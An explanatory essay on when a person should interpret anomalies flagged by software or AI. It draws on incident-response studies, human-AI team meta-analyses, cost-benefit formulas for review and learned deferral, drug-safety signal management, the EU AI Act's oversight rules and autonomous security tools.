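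Bainbridge wrote mostly about a lone operator, but teams usually handle serious anomalies. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, examined fault management in aircraft, spacecraft and operating theatres. People in these settings have to keep the process safe while they diagnose the fault.

*Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* applies this approach to failures at internet companies. It divides the work into recognising what needs explaining, proposing and testing explanations, and revising the plan. The three overlap because each repair attempt changes the system and may produce new surprises.

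In one incident, a website slowed down before dawn. Some engineers blamed the memory cache, which stores frequently used data, and others blamed the network. A network engineer with access to better measurements found that backups were filling the link between two data centres. Another engineer then remembered that the team had changed the backups' destination earlier that week. The change caused no problems until the weekly backup began days later. The team reversed the change.

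In a second incident, some requests to a site were vanishing, but too few to trigger the standard alarms. One engineer noticed through an email alert he had set up himself. The team removed some test machines, which did not help. A network engineer then found a forgotten rule that was sending requests to a machine that no longer existed. Removing that rule and a newer one solved the problem, but the team never agreed on why the newer rule had reactivated the old one.

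These teams succeeded partly because their members knew different things and had access to different records, so together they could list more possible causes than any one of them could alone. They also made some of the same mistakes as AI agents, such as favouring recent changes even when the evidence suggested another cause. The study shows how such teams work, but it covers only four incidents, which is too few to estimate how often they are right.

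In *An Open Letter To Monitoring/Metrics/Alerting Companies*, a 2015 post on his blog Kitchen Soap, software engineer John Allspaw objected to advertising that promised to relieve engineers of diagnosis. He argued that no product would ever detect every anomaly at the right time, and that engineers often cannot take a component out of service to examine it. Testing an explanation on a running system can make the failure worse. He wanted tools that would help the team investigate, and said he would choose one as he would choose a new colleague.

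Allspaw also wrote that his engineers would "always be smarter" than the vendors' code. That claim is harder to defend now that agents correctly diagnose many injected faults, but his design advice doesn't depend on it. Engineers who will have to take over when a tool fails need to see what it has checked and what it has ruled out.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that, on average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. If people and machines make different mistakes, a team should instead do better than either alone. In one example in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the team 69%.

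*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a pattern hidden by the average. Human-AI teams typically outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when the person was better at the task, but adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was better. Teaming also lowered performance on decisions and improved it on creative work.

The same researchers have since automated their review and limited it to generative AI, such as language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams still beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 review. The individual results vary widely. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction,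 with only small human checks.

Simple arithmetic shows why a reviewer can lower accuracy. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of yes-or-no cases. The reviewer overturns a share c of its wrong answers and a share b of its right ones. Review improves accuracy only if

c × (1 − a) > b × a

Bono's analysts overturned 54% of the agent's wrong clearances and 14% of its correct ones. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if fewer than about 79% of clearances are correct. If 95% were correct, reviewing 1,000 clearances would catch 27 of the 50 missed attacks but wrongly flag 133 harmless emails.

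Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the agent cleared, and most of the agent's benefit came from skipping them. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and checked only the emails it had flagged found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without the agent, or 3.1 times as many under less favourable assumptions. But they would miss the 27 attacks among the cleared emails, and a company that fears one successful attack more than 133 false alarms may prefer to keep checking those emails.

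Doctors may also fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which giving physicians a language model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained its output. These features may not have caused the differences, because the experiments that had them may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Dividing the work still makes sense if the person's part draws on something the AI lacks.

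### What a person can add

Human reviewers can know context that nobody put in the data. In Kim and colleagues' project, a customer recorded a value of 1.5 every day, then switched to recording it once a week. Software that spread the weekly figures over several days got values of 0.3, which looked too low, and software that added up the daily figures got a weekly total of 4.5, which looked too high. An expert explained that the timing didn't matter as long as each entry was 1.5.

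An AI system could use that fact if someone wrote it down, just as it could have read a log of the change to the backups. It cannot look up what people know but have not recorded. It could ask them, but it would have to detect that something was missing and identify whom to ask.

People can also order new tests, and so could an AI system with the right permissions. Deciding how much freedom to give the AI is harder, because a badly chosen test on a live system can take down a website that was only slow.

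The third contribution is knowing what the result is for. An engineer can program a system to account for the station's readings feeding a frost warning, so that it treats a possible cold front as urgent even when a software fault is more likely. But users may want different things from the same data. Some of Kim and colleagues' experts wanted daily detail to trace causes, while others found it too variable to act on and preferred summaries. The developers resolved this by showing both views together. A program could have proposed that compromise, but the experts still had to say whether it suited them.

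## When should a person have to interpret an anomaly?

A reviewer may know things that no database records, but reviewers' time is expensive and most anomalies don't need it. Suppose a program interprets the mountain station's odd readings, and a wrong interpretation costs the fruit growers who rely on them $20,000, either in lost fruit or in needless frost protection. If the program is wrong 4% of the time, and an engineer who checks its answer would correct half of the mistakes, the average gain from a check is

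0.04 × $20,000 × 0.5 = $400

If the check costs $150, it is worth making, but not for a ski resort that would lose only $500 from the same mistake, because the resort's gain would be only $10.

In general, review pays when

p × L × r > C

where p is the chance that the automated interpretation is wrong, L is the loss if the mistake stands, r is the chance that the reviewer corrects it, and C is the cost of the review. The growers should therefore pay for a check whenever p is above 1.5%, and the resort only when it is above 60%. If reviewers corrected every mistake, this would be the same as Chow's rule for abstaining.

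Reviewers also turn right answers into wrong ones, as the security analysts did with harmless emails. Let b be the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct interpretation, and M the loss this causes. Review then pays when

p × L × r − (1 − p) × M × b > C

If b is 1% and M is also $20,000, the reviewer's mistakes cost an average of $192 per check, leaving a net gain of $208, which still exceeds $150. If b is 2%, they cost $384 and review no longer pays. But the two kinds of mistake often have different costs. If overturning a correct interpretation only means sending a technician up the mountain for $1,000, a 2% rate costs about $19 per check.

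### When the program is wrong about its own reliability

The estimate of p usually comes from the program whose answer is in doubt. For example, the program that left shared software faults off its list reported with 99.6% confidence that the cold front was real. That made p seem to be 0.4% and a check seem worth only $40. If the list had included such a fault, p would have been about 80% and a check would have been worth about $8,000.

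If records show that the program's lists missed the true cause 5% of the time, p is at least 5% and a check is worth at least $500. But a new kind of anomaly has no such record, and its miss rate may be far higher than the average for familiar ones. The value of r is also uncertain, because the reviewer may not think of the true cause either.

One precaution is to require a review after events that don't depend on the program's judgment, such as a software update or the installation of a new instrument. Another is to audit a random sample of the program's interpretations, whatever confidence level it assigned them. If engineers audit 400 cases and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that auditing every case would reveal mistakes in fewer than 0.75% of them. Since engineers find only half of all mistakes, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, the level at which the growers can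 skip routine checks. At $150 each, the audits cost $60,000, so they suit a program that handles many thousands of cases.

Audits are much better at exposing repeated mistakes than single ones. If engineers audit 2% of cases, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 50 readings corrupted by the same software fault, but only a 2% chance of seeing a unique event. The sample has to be random, because engineers who audit only the cases that the program marked as doubtful will never see the mistakes it made in the others.

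### Learning when to ask

Learned deferral uses past cases to predict whether a person would do better than the machine. For each case x, a model estimates the chance h(x) that a reviewer would interpret it correctly and the chance m(x) that the machine would. It refers the case when

(h(x) − m(x)) × L > C

Suppose the machine is 90% likely to be right about a certain kind of reading, and an engineer who knows the station's history is 97% likely. With $20,000 at stake, the difference is worth $1,400, so the system should refer the case. For another kind of reading, the machine may be 60% likely to be right and the engineer 55%. A rule based on the machine's confidence alone would refer that case too, but learned deferral would not. If neither answer is good enough to act on, collecting more evidence is better.

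To train such a model, engineers need cases for which they know the machine's answer, the reviewer's answer and the truth. If people review only the cases that the machine refers, the training data won't include their answers on the others. Random audits of those other cases provide the missing answers. The model also needs retraining when working conditions change, since a reviewer who handles 20 cases a day may do worse with 200. For a new kind of anomaly, the model has no past cases to learn from and can only extrapolate from cases that look similar.

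### What matters when the numbers are missing

When nobody can estimate p reliably, five facts about the situation still help to decide whether a person should interpret the anomaly.

Whether a person should interpret an anomaly depends partly on whether its possible causes are known. A reading of −53.3 from an Andrews logger has a documented meaning, and engineers can count how often a program interprets it correctly. When the possible causes are not all known, the program's confidence accounts only for the explanations on its list.

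An independent test may settle the question more cheaply than a reviewer. In the earlier example, entering 5 °C into the station's software and getting 5 °C back lowered the probability of a software fault from 80% to about 4%. With $20,000 at stake, a $150 review is still worthwhile at that probability. A second test that would miss the fault one time in 100, and that could not fail for the same reason as the first, would lower the probability to about 0.04%, and a review aimed at that fault would then be worth about $4.

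Mistakes do less harm when they can be reversed. If the program labels a correct reading as a fault but keeps the original, someone can restore the reading years later, as the World Meteorological Organization did with Greenland's record cold. A later review cannot recover a reading that the program has deleted.

Human review is useless when it takes longer than the decision allows. An engineer who needs an hour to interpret a reading cannot help with a decision due in ten minutes. In such cases people have to decide beforehand which actions the machine may take and what it should do when its interpretation is uncertain.

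Whoever pays for a review may not bear the loss from a mistake. Suppose the station's operator would bear $500 of the $20,000 loss and the growers would bear the rest. A $150 check would be worth $400 to everyone combined but only $10 to the operator, so the operator would skip it. This is a reason for contracts or laws to require reviews that companies would not otherwise pay for.

### Three contrasting cases

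*RevolIACT* (Paneque, Jobst and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a worldwide array of small telescopes to observe gamma rays, the most energetic form of light. Gamma-ray bursts are brightest at these energies in their first minutes, but existing telescopes of this kind often start observing too late. For example, the H.E.S.S. group began observing a burst in July 2018 about ten hours after a satellite detected it.

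Paneque and colleagues suggest that each station could have its own AI agent, while a central agent would rank incoming alerts and assign telescopes to them "without waiting for a human decision". This is a reasonable case for automation. A person who took 15 minutes to interpret an alert would miss the brightest part of the burst, and a telescope that turns to the wrong place can turn back. However, it may miss a burst elsewhere in the meantime, because it can watch only one region at a time. Paneque and colleagues leave the ranking method to future work, so nobody yet knows how well it would work.

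The mountain station's cold reading leaves a little more time for human review. The program can immediately send growers a provisional frost warning and test the software while they prepare. An engineer can then review the evidence before anyone corrects the permanent record.

A suspected side effect of a medicine is different on almost every point:

| | Gamma-ray alert | Cold reading | Suspected side effect |
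|---|---|---|---|
| Possible causes | Mostly known, some new | Mostly known | Open-ended |
| Independent test | Another telescope, if one is free | Known input or separate thermometer | Separate patient data |
| Can a mistake be reversed? | The telescope can turn back, but a missed burst is gone | The record can, but frost damage can't | Often not |
| Time to act | Minutes | Perhaps an hour | Usually months |
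| Who bears the loss? | Astronomers | Growers | Patients |
| Sensible arrangement | The machine acts and people audit it later | The machine warns and an engineer reviews | People assess the evidence before the advice changes |

### How drug regulators separate a signal from a conclusion

Clinical trials usually involve too few people to reveal rare side effects, so regulators also collect reports of suspected ones from doctors, patients and companies. Software then looks for medicines that appear with a particular problem unusually often, which statisticians call disproportionality. Suppose a database contains these invented numbers:

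| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other medicines | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver injury accounts for 2% of reports about the medicine and 0.5% of reports about the others. The proportional reporting ratio is therefore

(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = 4

The database doesn't count people who took the medicine without trouble, so it cannot give the risk, and the ratio does not mean that the medicine makes liver injury four times as likely. Doctors may prescribe the medicine mainly to people whose livers were already diseased, or a news story may have prompted more reports. Some reports may also be duplicates. If 15 of the 20 repeated cases already among the other five, removing them would lower the ratio to about 1.

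The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) defines a signal as information that suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and an event, and that is likely enough "to justify verificatory action". A high ratio can help to raise a signal, but people still have to judge whether it deserves investigation.

The EMA, national regulators and the companies that sell medicines all look for signals, and whoever finds one must validate it. Validation means checking whether the supporting data justify further analysis, according to *EudraVigilance*, an article about the EMA's guideline. For medicines approved centrally for the whole EU, a member of the EMA's safety committee must then confirm the signal. For nationally approved medicines, a lead country usually does this. If there is no lead country, the authority that validated the signal also confirms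 it, which makes the second check less independent.

The committee then decides how urgent the signal is, assesses the evidence and recommends what to do. It can conclude that routine monitoring is enough, ask the company for more data or a new study, or recommend a change to the medicine's official information. When it asks for data, the company usually has two months to reply and the committee takes another 60 days to assess the answer. This gives the committee time to look for evidence missing from the original reports, though it would be too slow for a gamma-ray burst. If a company thinks a signal may be an emerging safety issue, it has to notify the authorities separately.

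This system lets software search widely without treating its output as a medical judgement. Every organisation also has to record its analyses, decisions and reasons, so if a later study contradicts the committee, investigators can find out which step went wrong.

More capable AI could take over more of these steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, a December 2025 report by CIOMS, an international council of medical organisations, bases the amount of human oversight on how much harm a mistake could do and whether the AI works unchecked. It distinguishes a "human in the loop", who decides together with the machine, from a "human on the loop", who checks a result the machine produced alone. Sorting duplicate reports might need only occasional checks, but a decision to withdraw a medicine would need much closer human involvement.

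CIOMS also recommends setting acceptable performance levels in advance and continuing to measure quality once the system is in use. Because signals are rare, it suggests adding extra examples of them to the test data. Such a test can show how many signals a system detects, but it will overstate the share of alarms that are real unless the testers correct for the added examples. Formal evaluation of a signal should use independent data, such as a separate study, so that the reports that raised the suspicion aren't also used to confirm it.

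The CIOMS report accepts that some AI systems could eventually develop refined medical and scientific judgement, and it does not permanently reserve medical judgement for people. Even such a system would need evidence from outside the original reports to establish that a medicine causes harm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes many AI systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect and address anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override the system or stop it safely. Oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

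Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but it does not generally require a person to interpret every anomaly. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The second check helps less if the same resemblance misleads both people.

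Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians trained in the critical use of AI still did worse when its advice contained planted errors. The Act also calls for organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers training, authority and support, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains. These could matter more than a warning, because a reviewer who lacks the time to investigate or the authority to overrule the machine will correct few of its mistakes.

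None of these requirements applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July. For the uses listed above, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For high-risk AI in products covered by existing EU safety law, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems put on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

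### Acting without waiting for people

In *Agentic AI for Autonomous Anomaly Management in Complex Systems*, Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar (2025) argue for letting agents detect, interpret and respond to anomalies with little human involvement. They think waiting for experts to explain an anomaly is too slow for systems that change continuously. Experts also specialise, so the teams responsible for different parts of a system may disagree about how serious a problem is or how to fix it. An agent could combine information from all the parts and respond immediately.

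One of their examples is Darktrace's security software, which learns how each device and user on a network normally behaves and can isolate a device or block its traffic without human approval. An attacker might copy a company's files in the time it takes an analyst to open the alert, so a quick response is valuable. But the software can interrupt legitimate work, and Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar acknowledge that it may be hard to establish why the software acted and who is accountable.

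Their paper reviews other research and does not measure how often autonomous systems interpret anomalies correctly. Its other main example, a system for maintaining ships, mostly answers users' questions about faults. They also concede that agents still need human oversight in open-ended settings, partly because agents lack moral agency and "adaptive intuition". Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so an argument based on what they lack may not hold for long. They are also concerned that systems trained in similar ways may all fail together, which would remain a problem even with much better agents. For example, a hundred companies that use the same agent could misinterpret the same new anomaly on the same day.

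Ding and colleagues, who worked with the bank's fraud analysts, argue for keeping people involved. They observed in 2023 that organisations rarely used fully autonomous anomaly detection, because a statistical outlier may have no practical importance. In high-stakes work, policies often require a person to examine the case, for example when software flags a hospital as fraudulent or a card user as malicious. One good reason for such policies is that a false accusation harms the hospital or card user, who had no say in how many false accusations are acceptable. A better detector would produce fewer of them but would not remove this reason.

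Mandatory review can also fail. If tired reviewers approve nearly everything and correct only 5% of mistakes instead of half, the $400 gain in the growers' example falls to $40, which is less than the review costs. An organisation can detect this by planting known mistakes among the cases, as Bono did in the phishing experiment, and measuring how many its reviewers correct. Even with good reviewers, requiring review of every anomaly would be wasteful. For 1,000 anomalies with $500 at stake in each, it would cost $150,000 and save $10,000.

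A company can often let software take the urgent action and leave the interpretation to a person. If an employee's laptop starts copying thousands of files at night, security software can disconnect it immediately, because waiting until morning to reconnect it usually does little harm. The employee may be stealing the files, an intruder may be using the employee's password, or someone may have rescheduled a backup. Before the company accuses anyone, a person should check the backup schedule and the login records, and ask the employee.
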